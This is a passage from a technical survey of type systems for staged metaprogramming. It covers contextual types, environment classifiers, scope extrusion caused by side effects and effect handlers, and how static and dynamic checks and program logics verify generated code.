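The quote rule differs from the S4 rule only in checking `e` in the environment Ψ instead of an empty one. In the use rule, σ (sigma) is a *substitution*, which supplies an expression of the right type for every variable in Ψ. If Ψ is empty, both rules reduce to the S4 rules.

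The power generator can now build a bare expression instead of a function:

```
let rec power n =
  if n = 0 then box (b => 1)
  else let box u = power (n-1) in box (b => b * u[b])
```

The generator has type `int -> [b : int] int`. For exponent 2 it produces `box (b => b * (b * 1))`, with no unnecessary function calls, because `u[b]` inserts the earlier code and immediately replaces its variable with `b`. To get a function that the program can run, the generator wraps the result as `box (fun y -> v[y])`, where `v` stands for the code just produced. This has type `[] (int -> int)`, with an empty list of unbound variables.

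The ordinary run function accepts only code whose list of unbound variables is empty. To run open code, a program has to supply values for the missing variables. If `u` has the context `[x : int]` and stands for `x + 1`, then `u[5]` gives 6. In a language with exceptions, the program can instead supply an expression that raises an exception. Nanevski and colleagues show that the program then fails only if execution reaches the missing variable. MetaOCaml's check is coarser because it refuses open code even when the missing variable is in a branch that would never execute.

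The list is less convenient for values that the generator already has. In the program `let x = 10 in run .<x + 10>.`, the code mentions `x` directly. This example comes from *Bounded Modal Type Theory*, a draft that argues that contextual types can't represent such persistence directly. The programmer has to list a variable and then supply it:

```
let x = 10 in
let box u = box (y => y + 10) in u[x]
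```

The draft proposes a type for code that is valid in every scope containing at least the variables of a given scope. This lets code mention existing variables and still be run. The proposal is so far a pure calculus, not a programming language.

Nanevski and colleagues concede that classifiers may be more concise on some examples and better suited to type inference, but they object that the added complexity makes it hard to reason formally about whether staged programs are correct. The inference algorithm of Calcagno and colleagues removes much of the notational burden, though the labels remain in the theory.

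### One fragment in four systems

The differences are easiest to see in the expression `x + 1`, where `x` is the parameter of a function that the generator is still building.

| System | Type of the code `x + 1` | Can a program run it? | Type of the code `fun x -> x + 1` | Can a program run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 box type | none | no | `□(int -> int)` | yes |
| Linear-time calculus | `○int` | no | `○(int -> int)` | no |
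| Environment classifiers | `int code^α` | no | `(int -> int) runnable`, after `close` | yes |
| Contextual types | `[x : int] int` | only with an expression for `x` | `[] (int -> int)` | yes |

Classifiers and contextual types both allow open fragments and runnable functions, but unlike a contextual type, the label α identifies a scope without listing the variables in it. If the generator builds `.<fun x -> fun y -> ...>.`, both variables have the same label in Taha and Nielsen's system, and the type `int code^α` doesn't show whether the code uses `x`, `y`, both or neither. *Refined* environment classifiers, which are needed for mutable storage in the next section, give each function its own label.

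### Translating classifiers into contexts

*Compiling Environment Classifiers to Contextual Modal Types* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) connects the two approaches with a compiler from a language with refined classifiers and mutable storage to one with contextual types.

The compiler replaces each label with the list of variables in its scope. Suppose a generator is building `fun x -> fun y -> ...`, where α labels the scope of `x` and β the scope of `y`. To find the list for β, the compiler starts with `y`, moves outward to α, adds `x`, and stops at the empty outermost scope. The type `int code^β` therefore becomes `[x : int, y : int] int`, and `int code^α` becomes `[x : int] int`.

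The source language lets code from an outer scope appear in an inner one, since everything visible outside is visible inside too. In the target language, the lists of variables have to match, so the compiler inserts a substitution that maps the outer `x` to the inner `x`. A generator that works in any scope becomes a function that takes the list of variables as one argument and sometimes a substitution as another, so the target language has to treat substitutions as ordinary values.

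Chen and colleagues proved two theorems about the compiler in the proof assistant Agda. The first is that a well-typed source program always compiles to a well-typed target program. The second is that if a source program of closed code type produces code, its compiled version produces the same code, and if either one runs forever, so does the other. Contextual types are thus at least as expressive as these classifiers. The proof covers only two stages, and neither language has a run construct. They left it out because mutable storage already makes scope safety difficult and because, they say, tracking open code for run works in a similar way. The theorems are therefore about building well-scoped code, and only indirectly about when a program may run it.

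They conjecture that translating in the other direction is difficult. Their example, in the notation used above, is

```
let box u = box (y => y * 2) in
box (fun x -> u[x])
```

This produces `fun x -> x * 2`. The first line creates the fragment `y * 2` outside any function, and the second line connects its `y` to the parameter `x`. With classifiers, a generator can write `y * 2` only inside a function that binds `y`, because every label belongs to a scope that already exists. A programmer could write the generator `fun y -> .<.~y * 2>.` instead, but that is a function that builds code, not open code that can be typed by itself.

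This difference matters when the code comes from elsewhere, such as a language model or another person, because it is written outside the function that will contain it. With a contextual type, the program can state in advance which variables the code may use, check the code against that list, and bind the variables afterwards.

### A contextual type as a specification

Suppose an application stores numbers under names, and a programmer wants a piece of code that computes one integer and has no access to the application except through a function for reading stored numbers. A contextual type for this is

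```
[read : string -> int] int
```

The function `read` takes a name and returns the number stored under it. The type admits the following programs, among many others:

- `7`, because the code doesn't have to use `read`.
- `read "width" * read "height"`, which produces an integer and mentions only the permitted function.
- `(fun n -> n * n) (read "width")`, because the code may bind variables of its own.

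It excludes these:

- `read "width" > 10`, because the result is a truth value.
- `read 5`, because `read` requires a string.
- `read`, because the result is a function and not an integer.
- `write "width" 0`, because `write` is not in the list. It doesn't matter that the application may have a function of that name.

Pientka's lecture notes *Contextual Modal Type Theory* (2025) give a smaller example, the type `[x : int] int`, which admits `0`, `x` and `x * x`. Like the earlier type, it allows more than one program and leaves many properties unconstrained. Code of the earlier type could call `read "salary"`, since `"salary"` is also a string, or read the same number a million times.

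When the program uses the code, it supplies a function for `read`. If `u` stands for the code and `lookup` is the application's function for reading stored data, then `u[lookup]` runs the code on that data. For a test, the programmer could write `u[fun name -> 10]`, and `read "width" * read "height"` would give 100 without reading any stored data.

Multiplication is also a function, but it isn't in the list. On a strict reading, `*` would be a free variable, and even `2 * 3` would need a context that permits it. Formal calculi usually avoid this by treating such operations as built-in constants. In *Meta-programming with Names and Necessity*, Nanevski (2002) says a term depends on a name if the name must be defined before the term can be evaluated. In his example, the polynomial X³ + 3X²Y + 3XY² + Y³ depends on X and Y, but not on addition, multiplication or exponentiation, because the language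 already provides them.

If a language treats its whole standard library this way, the specification above gives little protection. OCaml's `Sys.command`, for example, runs a string as a shell command and returns its integer exit code. `Sys.command "rm -r data"` would then be closed code of type `int`, because every name in it has a definition. It would satisfy both `[read : string -> int] int` and `□int`, but running it would delete a directory.

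For the list to serve as a set of permissions, the language designer must make functions that reach files, the network or the shell available only through it. Harmless operations such as `*` can remain constants. The code variables in Δ can't be used to bypass this restriction, because code that needs `write` can appear inside other code only with a substitution that supplies a function for `write`, and that function must come from the permitted names.

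After this division, the type excludes `Sys.command "rm -r data"`. But `Sys.command` has type `string -> int`, the type required for `read`. If the programmer wrote `u[Sys.command]` by mistake, the checker would accept it, and the harmless-looking `read "width"` would run `width` as a shell command.

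## How side effects break the scope guarantee, and the repairs

The soundness theorem for MetaML covers only generators without *side effects*. A side effect is anything a computation does besides returning a value, such as changing a mutable cell or raising an exception. A well-typed generator with side effects can move code containing a variable to a place where nothing binds that variable, a problem known as *scope extrusion*.

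### How a variable leaves its scope

A single mutable cell is enough to cause the problem. Calcagno, Moggi and Sheard, in *Closed Types for a Safe Imperative MetaML*, give an example that looks like this in MetaOCaml notation:

```
let r = ref .<1>.
let f = .<fun x -> .~(r := .<x + 1>.; .<2>.)>.
let c = !r
```

The typing rules accept every line. The cell `r` has type `int code ref`, so it can hold any code that would produce an integer, and `.<x + 1>.` is such code. Generation then goes as follows:

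1. The program creates `r`, which holds `.<1>.`.
2. The generator starts to build a function and picks a fresh name for the parameter, say `x_1`.
3. To fill the gap in the body, it writes `.<x_1 + 1>.` into `r` and then returns `.<2>.`.
4. It finishes the function, which is `fun x_1 -> 2`.
5. The last line reads `r` and gets `.<x_1 + 1>.`, but the only binding of `x_1` was inside the finished function.

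When Calcagno and colleagues ran `c` in MetaML, the system crashed. The soundness proof requires every step of evaluation to preserve types, but step 5 doesn't. `c` should have type `int code`, but `x_1 + 1` has no type where `x_1` is undeclared.

It can be perfectly safe to store open code in a cell. Kiselyov, Kameyama and Sudo, in *Refined Environment Classifiers*, use a cell to build up the power function, much like this:

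```
let cube = .<fun x -> .~(
  let r = ref .<1>. in
  for i = 1 to 3 do r := .<x * .~(!r)>. done;
  !r)>.
```

Each pass through the loop adds a multiplication, and the output is `fun x_1 -> x_1 * (x_1 * (x_1 * 1))`. The generator creates the cell and reads it for the last time while still building the function, so the code never leaves the scope of `x`.

Effect handlers can also cause scope extrusion. An effect handler resembles an exception handler. When a program performs an effect, OCaml pauses the computation and passes control to the nearest handler. The handler also receives a *continuation*, which is a value that represents the rest of the paused computation. It can resume the continuation or discard it. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Handling Scope Checks (Extended Version)*, begin with a program like this one, where `Extrude` is an effect that the programmer has declared:

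```
try .<let x = 3 in .~(perform (Extrude .<x>.))>.
with effect (Extrude y), k -> .<.~y + 1>.
```

The generator starts to build `let x_1 = 3 in ...` and performs `Extrude` with the code `.<x_1>.`. Control jumps to the handler, which binds `y` to that code and `k` to the continuation that would finish the `let`. The handler discards `k` and returns `.<x_1 + 1>.`, so the `let` is never finished and `x_1` has no binding.

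Changing the handler to `continue k .<.~y + 1>.` makes the program safe, because the handler then sends the new code back to where the generator paused. The generator finishes the `let`, producing `let x_1 = 3 in x_1 + 1`. In both versions, the handler builds `x_1 + 1` outside the scope of `x_1`, but the second version returns the code to that scope.

### Why generators use side effects

Forbidding side effects in generators would restore the theorem, but it would also make many optimizations awkward to write. A typical one is let-insertion, which can save the generated program from repeating a computation by giving the result a name. Kiselyov and Yallop (2022), in *Let (Rec) Insertion without Effects, Lights or Magic*, give a small example. A straightforward generator might produce

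```
fun x -> (let y = 1 + 2 in x + y)
```

which repeats the addition `1 + 2` at every call. It would be better to produce

```
let y = 1 + 2 in fun x -> x + y
```

The difficulty is that the definition of `y` comes before the function in the output, but the generator determines that `y` is needed only while it is building the function's body.

Loops make the savings larger. Lee and colleagues use a generator for matrix multiplication, whose output is essentially

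```
for i = 0 to n-1 do
  for k = 0 to n-1 do
    for j = 0 to n-1 do
      c.(i).(j) <- c.(i).(j) + a.(i).(k) * b.(k).(j)
    done
  done
done
```

The value `a.(i).(k)` doesn't depend on `j`, so the program could look it up once before the innermost loop. For matrices with 100 rows and columns, this reduces a million lookups to 10,000. The generator reaches the lookup only when it writes the innermost statement. At that point it performs an effect, and a handler at the top of the `k` loop's body builds

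```
.<let y = .~lookup in .~(continue rest .<y>.)>.
```

Here `lookup` is the code `a.(i).(k)`, and `rest` is the continuation, which builds the remainder of the loop body. The handler therefore places the `let` outside the `j` loop, and the innermost statement uses the variable `y` in place of the lookup.

The programmer has to name the loop where the definition should go, and can easily name the wrong one. Naming the `i` loop puts `let y = a.(i).(k)` outside the `k` loop, where `k` is unbound. Reordering loops can also break a correct generator. The version by Lee and colleagues moves `b.(k).(j)` to the top of the `j` loop's body, which is safe as long as the `k` loop is outside the `j` loop. If someone swaps these two loops to make better use of memory and changes nothing else, the definition again lands outside the `k` loop.

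Generators can do the same work without side effects if every function in the generator takes the rest of the generation as an extra argument. Kameyama, Kiselyov and Shan report in *Closing the Stage* that this style has proved inconvenient. Kiselyov and Yallop handle let-insertion differently. In their design, a new definition stays attached to the code that uses it and moves outward as that code becomes part of larger expressions, until it reaches a point the programmer has marked. MetaOCaml now works this way, so let-insertion no longer needs general side effects. But the programmer can still mark the wrong point, and Kiselyov and Yallop had not yet reached their goal of a type system that would reject such mistakes.

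### Scope errors in LMS

Lightweight Modular Staging (LMS) is a staging library for Scala. It marks later-stage values by their types, so adding two values of type `Rep[Int]` writes an addition into the generated program instead of performing it. LMS stores that program as a graph of operations, which makes code easy to move. In *RandIR*, Ofenbeck, Rompf and Püschel describe extending LMS, mostly to solve performance problems in their own application.

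According to Lee and colleagues, this refactoring used side effects to move code and accidentally caused scope extrusion. One resulting error, "forward reference extends over definition of value x1620", pointed to a generated line that called a function with twelve arguments, all with names like `x1123`. The causes were often very simple, but LMS processed a large piece of code before it failed, and the message didn't show which part of the generator was at fault. Typed staging is supposed to make this kind of debugging unnecessary.

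RandIR, a tool from Ofenbeck and colleagues, tests such systems for faults. It assembles random programs from a list of operations, runs each one both through LMS and as ordinary Scala, and compares the results. When the results differ, it searches for the smallest program that still fails, which makes failures much easier to read. However, testing can't show that no faults remain.

### Keeping open code out of cells

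Calcagno and colleagues repair this by letting cells hold only values of a *closed type*. `int` is a closed type, but `int code` is not, because the code might contain free variables. Code without free variables has a separate closed type, `[int code]`, which plays much the same role as the box type of the previous section.

In the first example, `r` can then have type `[int code] ref`, since `.<1>.` is closed. The code `.<x + 1>.` has type `int code` but not `[int code]`, because it depends on `x`, so the checker rejects the assignment before the program can run.

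A function stored in a cell can contain code that mentions a variable outside its scope. For example, a cell of type `(int -> int) ref` could hold `fun y -> fst (y, .<x + 1>.)`, where `fst` returns the first member of a pair. This function only ever returns `y`, so the rest of the program can't access the code that mentions `x`. Calcagno and colleagues therefore treat a function type as closed whenever its result type is closed. They proved that well-typed programs in their language never cause a run-time error, and that programs without staging keep the types and behavior they had before. The second result would not hold if cells could not hold functions.

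But the rule also rejects the safe `cube` generator above and let-insertion through a cell, because in both the cell holds open code. The type system needs to track which scope a piece of code belongs to and whether the cell outlives that scope.

### Refined environment classifiers

Kiselyov and colleagues designed refined environment classifiers to provide this information. Besides giving each generated function its own label, their system records how the functions nest. The main rule, adapted from the version by Lee and colleagues, applies to functions inside brackets:

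```
 Γ, β, α ≤ β, (x : t1)^β ⊢^β e : t2      β is new
---------------------------------------------------
          Γ ⊢^α fun x -> e : t1 -> t2
```

Here α labels the scope around the function, and β is a new label for its body. The environment records that `x` belongs to β and that β lies inside α, written α ≤ β. Code of type `int code^α` can also be used as `int code^β`, but not vice versa.

With ε as the label of the outermost scope, the checker now rejects the first example:

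```
let r : int code^ε ref = ref .<1>.
let f = .<fun x -> .~(r := .<x + 1>.; .<2>.)>.
```

The cell holds code of type `int code^ε`, but `.<x + 1>.` has type `int code^β`, where β is the label of the function's body. Since β lies inside ε, the assignment is a type error. The programmer can't fix this by giving `r` the type `int code^β ref`, because β doesn't exist yet on the first line.

In `cube`, however, the generator creates the cell inside the function's body, where β exists. The cell can therefore have type `int code^β ref`, and the checker accepts the program. Kiselyov and colleagues embedded their system in OCaml, whose type checker infers nearly all of these types. Programmers have to write them only for functions that take code as an argument and use it in several scopes.

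*Staging with Control* (Oishi and Kameyama, 2017) extended refined classifiers from cells to operations that capture continuations. For effect handlers, Lee and colleagues use a simplified version of a later system. Their version requires any code that a program sends to a handler to be valid in the scope at the handler. This rule excludes the faulty `Extrude` program, because `x` is not in scope there. It also excludes the corrected program, even though its output would be well-scoped, because the rule ignores what the handler does with the code. The unsimplified system is more flexible and allows let-insertion.

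### More stages, run and earlier values

These systems all have two stages and no run operation. In August 2026, Murase and Igarashi extended refined classifiers to any number of stages, with run and cross-stage persistence. They found that nested brackets can hide a leaked variable from the type checker. Suppose a generator is building code that itself builds a function with parameter `x`, and it stores this in a cell:

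```
.<let y = .<x>. in 10>.
```

The stored code would produce the integer 10, so its type is `int code`. Its label could be ε, since the code at that level uses no local variable. The inner bracket depends on `x`, but the type of the whole expression doesn't show this, so the two-stage rules would let the code escape.

Murase and Igarashi solve the problem by restricting where a program may use labels as well as variables. Here the inner bracket needs the label of `x`, which the program may not use inside a bracket labeled ε, so the checker rejects it. If the programmer changes the outer bracket's label to one that permits it, the type of the stored code no longer matches the type of the cell, and the checker rejects that version too.

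The checker uses the same labels to let a program run code only where the scope that the code depends on is still available. It accepts `fun x -> run .<x>.`, where `x` already has a value, and rejects `.<fun x -> .~(run .<x>.)>.`, where `x` has no value yet.

Their system also lets a function work for every suitable label δ, so the `spower` function above can have the type `int -> int code^δ -> int code^δ`. Without this feature, the system could not accept generators like `spower`, which stand outside all generated functions but take code such as `.<x>.` as an argument. Murase and Igarashi consider the feature essential for realistic programs, and earlier work had discussed it only informally.

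### Checking scope while the generator runs

The alternative is to leave the type system alone and check for unbound variables during generation. Lee and colleagues compare three such checks. The two `Extrude` programs show how the checks differ, because both handlers build `x_1 + 1`. The faulty handler then returns this code as the final result, while the corrected handler resumes the continuation, which wraps the code in `let x_1 = 3 in ...`.

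The *lazy check* runs after generation is complete and searches the result for unbound variables. It reports an error for the faulty program, because `x_1` is unbound in the output, and accepts the corrected program, whose output has no unbound variables. The original MetaOCaml and LMS used lazy checks.

The lazy check never rejects a generator whose final output is well-scoped. But as the LMS errors show, its messages come late and refer to generated code that the programmer didn't write. Lee and colleagues add that in some systems a leaked variable can end up under the wrong binding before generation finishes. The variable is then bound, so a check for unbound variables can't detect the mistake.

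BER MetaOCaml uses an *eager check*, which examines each piece of code as the generator builds it. The system tracks the bindings currently under construction, and new code may use only their variables. When the handler builds `x_1 + 1`, the `let` is suspended and `x_1` is not among those variables, so the check immediately reports an error. The error message can point to the generator, and Kiselyov found that checking added negligible overhead.

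However, the eager check stops both programs, even though the second would have produced correct code. Its result is also hard to predict. The program passes if the handler sends `y` back unchanged with `continue k y`, because the handler hasn't built any code, but it fails if the handler sends back `.<.~y + 0>.`.

Lee and colleagues show how this could affect a useful generator. Some processors can multiply and add in a single instruction, which is faster but may round differently. A programmer might let a handler choose between this instruction and ordinary arithmetic, so one matrix generator can produce both versions. The eager check rejects both, because the handler builds the expression outside the loops that bind `i`, `j` and `k`. Kiselyov had known since 2014 that the check could reject safe programs that use continuations, but had not seen it happen in practice. It is therefore unclear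 how often this would matter to working programmers.

The *Cause-for-Concern check*, which Lee and colleagues designed and implemented in MacoCaml, takes continuations into account. It works like the eager check with one exception:

1. When the generator performs `Extrude`, control leaves the scope of `x_1`, but the continuation could still return there. The check therefore *mutes* `x_1`, which means that it temporarily ignores this variable.
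2. The handler builds `x_1 + 1`, and the check lets it pass.
3. In the corrected program, the handler resumes the continuation. This restores the `let`, which binds `x_1`, and the program is accepted.
4. In the faulty program, the handler returns without resuming the continuation. Once nothing can resume it any more, the check stops ignoring `x_1` and reports an error.

In this short program, step 4 happens only at the end of generation. In a longer one, the check can report the error earlier, when generation reaches code outside the continuation.

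Lee and colleagues proved that the check reports an error whenever generation would otherwise end with an unbound variable. It can still reject a safe generator, for example one that builds a function around a leaked variable and then discards it. They also proved that if the check rejects a piece of code, any larger piece the generator could have built from it would also have contained a variable outside its scope. The check therefore rejects a safe generator only when that generator would have discarded the rejected code.

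The following table gives their results for five generators. The output of all five is well-scoped, so every rejection is a false alarm.

| What the generator does | Lazy | Eager | Cause-for-Concern | Refined classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the handler a variable bound outside it | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Sends out a variable bound inside, and discards it | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
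| Sends out such a variable, and gets it back unchanged | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Sends out such a variable `x`, and gets back `x + 0` | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Builds a function around a leaked variable, and discards it | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

None of the three dynamic checks detects every case where one binding hides another. If a handler can resume the same continuation twice, it can nest a binding inside a copy of itself and produce `fun x_1 -> fun x_1 -> ...`. MetaOCaml and MacoCaml prevent this by letting a program resume each continuation only once.

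### Choosing between static and dynamic checks

Kiselyov and colleagues say that a designer can have only two of three things: fast generated code, static guarantees and a system that people can use in practice. The history of the static systems supports this. Mint, a staged version of Java, forbids let-insertion across a binding. StagedHaskell, a library by Kameyama, Kiselyov and Shan, was the first system to swap nested loops and move constants out of them with a static guarantee of correct scope. But Lee and colleagues say that it often needs type annotations and that its error messages can be incomprehensible. Contextual Squid, a Scala system with contextual types, relied on compiler internals that Scala 3 no longer makes available, and its developer reported that some users found the types too burdensome.

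From such reports, Lee and colleagues conclude that users who can choose tend to prefer a simpler system with weaker guarantees. The evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the fact that widely used systems, such as Template Haskell and MetaOCaml, detect scope extrusion during or after generation.

A dynamic check also covers only one run. If the power generator leaks a variable only for exponents above 100, a static system rejects it at once, but a dynamic check finds nothing until someone runs the generator with such an exponent. Any check on a single piece of code from a language model has the same limit.

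In *Taming Scope Extrusion in Gradual Imperative Metaprogramming* (February 2026), Chen, Shetty and colleagues let programmers choose, for each part of a program, whether to add types. Their work began with a problem at Meta, where engineers generate data pipelines for machine learning using F3, a language embedded in Python. Python programmers often add types to only some parts of their code, so an all-or-nothing type system would not suit them.

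In the design of Chen and colleagues, a programmer can write a star in place of a label to mean that the scope is unknown. If the cell in the first example has type `int code^ε ref`, the checker rejects the program as before. If it has type `int code^★ ref`, the program passes the type checker and the system checks the scope during generation. The system attaches an identifier for the scope of `x` to the code `.<x + 1>.`. The cell originally held code for the outermost scope, so the assigned code must also be valid there. The identifier shows that it is not, and the program stops at the assignment.

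This dynamic check applies the same rule as the static one, so it stops the program at the assignment even if nothing would ever read the cell. In return, the programmer can switch between static and dynamic checking by changing an annotation. Chen and colleagues proved in Agda that the language never generates ill-scoped code, whichever labels the programmer leaves out. A programmer can share a fully labelled generator with a guarantee that it will never fail with a scope error, whereas one with stars may still stop with an error on an input its author never tried.

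## Specifying more than the type of generated code

MetaOCaml's type checker accepts all three of these definitions:

```
let always_one = .<fun (x : int) -> 1>.
let endless = .<let rec loop (x : int) : int = loop x in loop>.
let cleanup = .<Sys.remove "results.csv">.
```

`always_one`, `endless` and the code of a correct cube function all have the type `(int -> int) code`, but the function in `always_one` returns 1 for every input, and the function in `endless` never returns. `cleanup` has the type `unit code`. Since `unit` has only one value, `()`, code of this type is useful only for its side effects, which the type doesn't specify. Running `cleanup` deletes a file, but running `.<()>.`, which has the same type, does nothing.

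Code can also reach files through cross-stage persistence. *On Cross-Stage Persistence in Multi-Stage* points out that a persistent value can be a file descriptor, the handle a program uses to access an open file. Excluding `cleanup` requires a type that records side effects, or some other limit on what code can reach. The methods below mostly specify results.

### Types that contain sizes

Suppose a generator writes code to add two vectors whose length it already knows. For length 3 it could produce

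```
fun v w -> [| v.(0) + w.(0); v.(1) + w.(1); v.(2) + w.(2) |]
```

Here `[| ... |]` builds an array, and `v.(0)` is the first element of `v`. The function's type is `int array -> int array -> int array`, which doesn't include the length. With vectors of length 2 the function fails, and with vectors of length 5 it silently drops the last two sums. Kawata and Igarashi (2019) observe in *A Dependently Typed Multi-Stage Calculus* that MetaOCaml's type system can't prevent such mismatches.

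Their solution is to add *dependent types*, which are types that can contain values. For example, `Vector 3` is the type of vectors with three elements. The generator could then have the type

```
(n : int) -> (Vector n -> Vector n -> Vector n) code
```

If `n` is 3, the generated code accepts only vectors of length 3. A generator for matrix multiplication could produce code of type `Matrix a b -> Matrix b c -> Matrix a c`, so the first matrix must have as many columns as the second has rows.

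Staging complicates this because the length is a value, and a value may not exist at every stage. The calculus therefore accepts a type only where the value inside it is available. In simplified notation, with A as the list of labels for the surrounding brackets, the rule is

```
      Γ ⊢_A e : int
--------------------------
 Γ ⊢_A Vector e is a type
```

`Vector 3` is a type at every stage, but the checker rejects `.<fun x -> .~((fun (v : Vector x) -> ...) ...)>.` because the generator would need the length `x` before someone calls the generated function.

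The vector generator does the opposite and uses an early value in the type of later code. The programmer must mark that value with the persistence sign `%`, so the type inside the bracket is `Vector (%n)`. If `n` is 5, the generated function must also accept an ordinary `Vector 5`. Evaluation can't show that `Vector (%5)` and `Vector 5` are equal, because `%5` stays as it is until the code runs. Kawata and Igarashi therefore added special rules for such equalities.

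They proved that evaluation preserves types and that every program terminates. Termination excludes `endless`, but only because the calculus has no recursion, and that also excludes recursive generators like `spower`. Specifying only the size of a vector is also weak, since `fun v w -> v` has exactly the type required for vector addition.

### A logic for generators

A *program logic* is a set of rules for proving what a program computes. Berger and Tratt (2014), in *Program Logics for Homogeneous Generative Run-Time Meta-Programming*, developed the first one for programs that generate and run code. Their language is a variant of the S4 calculus, in which `box e` quotes closed code. A statement in the logic has the form

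```
{A} e :m {B}
```

This means that if the condition A is true, then `e` terminates with a result `m` for which B is true. For code, Berger and Tratt added the formula

```
u = box m {B}
```

The formula `u = box m {B}` means that `u` is a piece of code, that running it terminates, and that `B` is true of the result `m`. For example, `box (1 + 2)` satisfies `u = box m {m = 3}`.

The specification of a power generator is then

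```
{true} power :p {∀n ≥ 0. p • n = c {c = box f {∀x. f • x = xⁿ}}}
```

The dot stands for a function call that terminates. For every exponent n ≥ 0, the generator must therefore finish and return code, and running that code must give a function `f` that raises any integer to the power n. `endless` never meets this condition, and `always_one` meets it only for exponent 0. Anyone with the specification can prove, without reading the source of `power`, that `power 7` produces code for seventh powers.

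The rule for quoting is

```
          {A} e :m {B}
-------------------------------------   (quote)
 {true} box e :u {A ⇒ u = box m {B}}
```

Quoting `e` always terminates because it doesn't run `e`. The condition A therefore moves to the result, where it becomes a condition for the code to behave as specified. The other new rule, slightly simplified, covers using a piece of code:

```
 {A} e :m {B ⇒ m = box x {C}}     {B ⇒ C} e' :u {D}
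----------------------------------------------------   (unquote)
           {A} let box x = e in e' :u {D}
```

Berger and Tratt apply both rules to this program:

```
let box x = box (1 + 2) in box (x + 3)
```

The quote rule shows that `box (1 + 2)` is code with the result 3. It also shows that `box (x + 3)` is code with the result 6, provided that `x` is 3. The unquote rule combines these facts, so the whole program produces code with the result 6.

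The rule includes the condition B because quoted code may run forever. If a program names such code and then returns `box (1 + 2)` without using it, the program still terminates. Setting B to false lets us prove this with the rule without assuming anything about the unused code. However, the logic cannot express that a piece of code runs forever, and the strongest statement it allows about a quoted endless computation is that quoting it terminates.

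Berger and Tratt proved that their rules are complete relative to arithmetic, meaning that every true statement can be derived if the prover may use any true fact about numbers. The rules for unstaged programs stay essentially the same, so staging adds no work to proofs about code that doesn't use it. However, the language has no open code, mutable storage or files, so the logic can't be used to specify the side effect of `cleanup`.

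### Using the original program as the specification

Programmers often stage a program that already works, to make it faster. The original can then serve as the specification. Inoue and Taha (2016), in *Reasoning about multi-stage programs*, start from an example much like this one:

```
let rec power k b =
  match k with
  | 1 -> b
  | _ -> b * power (k-1) b
let rec genpow k b =
  match k with
  | 1 -> b
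  | _ -> .<.~b * .~(genpow (k-1) b)>.
let stpow k = Runcode.run .<fun y -> .~(genpow k .<y>.)>.
```

The *erasure* of a staged program is what remains after deleting every bracket, escape and run. Erasing `genpow` gives `power`, and erasing `stpow` gives `fun k -> fun y -> power k y`, which behaves like `power`. If a staged program always behaves like its erasure, the programmer can prove the necessary properties of `power` by ordinary means, and they will also hold for `stpow`.

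OCaml uses *call by value*, which means that it evaluates an argument before calling the function. For this setting, Inoue and Taha proved that if a staged program and its erasure both terminate with a constant, such as a number, then it is the same constant. The proof goes through *call by name*, where a function receives its argument unevaluated:

1. Staging only changes the order of evaluation, and the equations of call by name hold for any order. So if the staged program evaluates to a constant c, its erasure equals c under call by name.
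2. If the erasure evaluates to d under call by value, it also equals d under call by name.
3. Hence c equals d under call by name. Different constants are never equal there, so c and d are the same.

The remaining step for `stpow` is to prove that `stpow k m` and `power k m` both terminate with an integer for every positive `k` and every integer `m`. The proof, by induction on `k`, has to show that the generator finishes, that no staging is left in its output, and that the output gives an integer when `y` is `m`. It doesn't have to describe the output in detail, which helps most with heavily optimized code. Inoue and Taha used the method to verify a sophisticated generator whose exact output is hard to describe.

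The method also catches a wrong operator. If the programmer had typed `+` instead of `*` in `genpow`, the staged program would still match its erasure, but the erasure would no longer be `power`.

Without the termination conditions, a staged program can differ from its erasure. `stpow 0` never returns, because the generator counts down past 1 forever, whereas `power 0` immediately returns a function that runs forever only when somebody calls it. Tan and Wei give another example, in which `loop ()` never ends:

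```
let k (x : int code) (y : int code) = x in
k .<42>. .<loop ()>.
```

This returns code for 42 and discards the endless computation. The erasure, `k 42 (loop ())`, runs forever because OCaml evaluates `loop ()` before calling `k`. Copying code can also cause a mismatch, as with the repeated `ref 1` in the earlier power function.

Staging can even invalidate equations between programs that contain no staging. In ordinary OCaml, `(fun _ -> 0) x` can always replace `0` if `x` is in scope, because `x` has a value by the time the program reaches it. Inoue and Taha place both expressions in the gap of this generator:

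```
.<fun x -> .~((fun _ -> .<1>.) (...))>.
```

Filling the gap with `0` produces `.<fun x -> 1>.`. Filling it with `(fun _ -> 0) x` fails because the generator needs the value of `x` before the function exists. MetaOCaml's levels exclude this program, but Inoue and Taha work without types. They consider it unclear whether any type system would justify the usual proof method, which compares two expressions by substituting values for all their variables.

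Their theorem requires a termination proof for each program. The languages of Tan and Wei, with their automatic let-insertion, need no such proofs. A small example shows why they forbid mutable cells in the generator:

```
let r = ref 0 in
.<if b then .~(r := !r + 1; lift !r) else .~(lift !r)>.
```

Here `b` has no value until the generated program runs, so the generator has to write both branches. While writing the `then` branch, it increases `r` to 1 and inserts that value, and `r` is still 1 when it writes the `else` branch. The output is `if b then 1 else 1`, whereas the erasure runs only one branch and returns 1 or 0. Inserting `let` definitions doesn't help, because the generator's side effects cause the mistake.

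### When one piece of code can replace another

Two pieces of code are interchangeable if replacing one with the other never changes what the surrounding program does. Proving this directly would mean considering every possible surrounding program. *Contextual MetaML* provides a more manageable test for a language with contextual types and mutable cells. Its power generator, in the notation of the earlier sections, is

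```
let power_staged n =
  let y = ref (box (x => 1)) in
  for i = 1 to n do
    y := (let box u = !y in box (x => u[x] * x))
  done;
  let box u = !y in fun x -> u[x]
```

For exponent 3 this gives `fun x -> 1 * x * x * x`. The cell `y` holds open code that uses `x` before any function binds it. This is safe because the code's type, `[x : int] int`, lists `x`, and the last line supplies it.

The test uses *traces*, which record the calls and returns between a program and its surroundings. In one trace of `power_staged`, a call with exponent 3 returns a function, and calling that function with 2 returns 8. An unstaged version that runs a loop at every call has the same trace, since the loop is internal. The paper's theorem, called *full abstraction*, is that two programs have the same traces exactly when they are interchangeable. The two power functions have the same traces, so the faster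 one can safely replace the other. The theorem is the first such result for a MetaML-style language with mutable storage, which neither the logic of Berger and Tratt nor the theory of Inoue and Taha covers.

The paper also shows that variables for code behave differently from ordinary variables. If `x` is an ordinary integer variable, `x` and `x; x` are interchangeable, because evaluating `x` a second time changes nothing. Now let `u` be a variable that stands for code, and suppose that its code is

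```
r := !r + 1; !r
```

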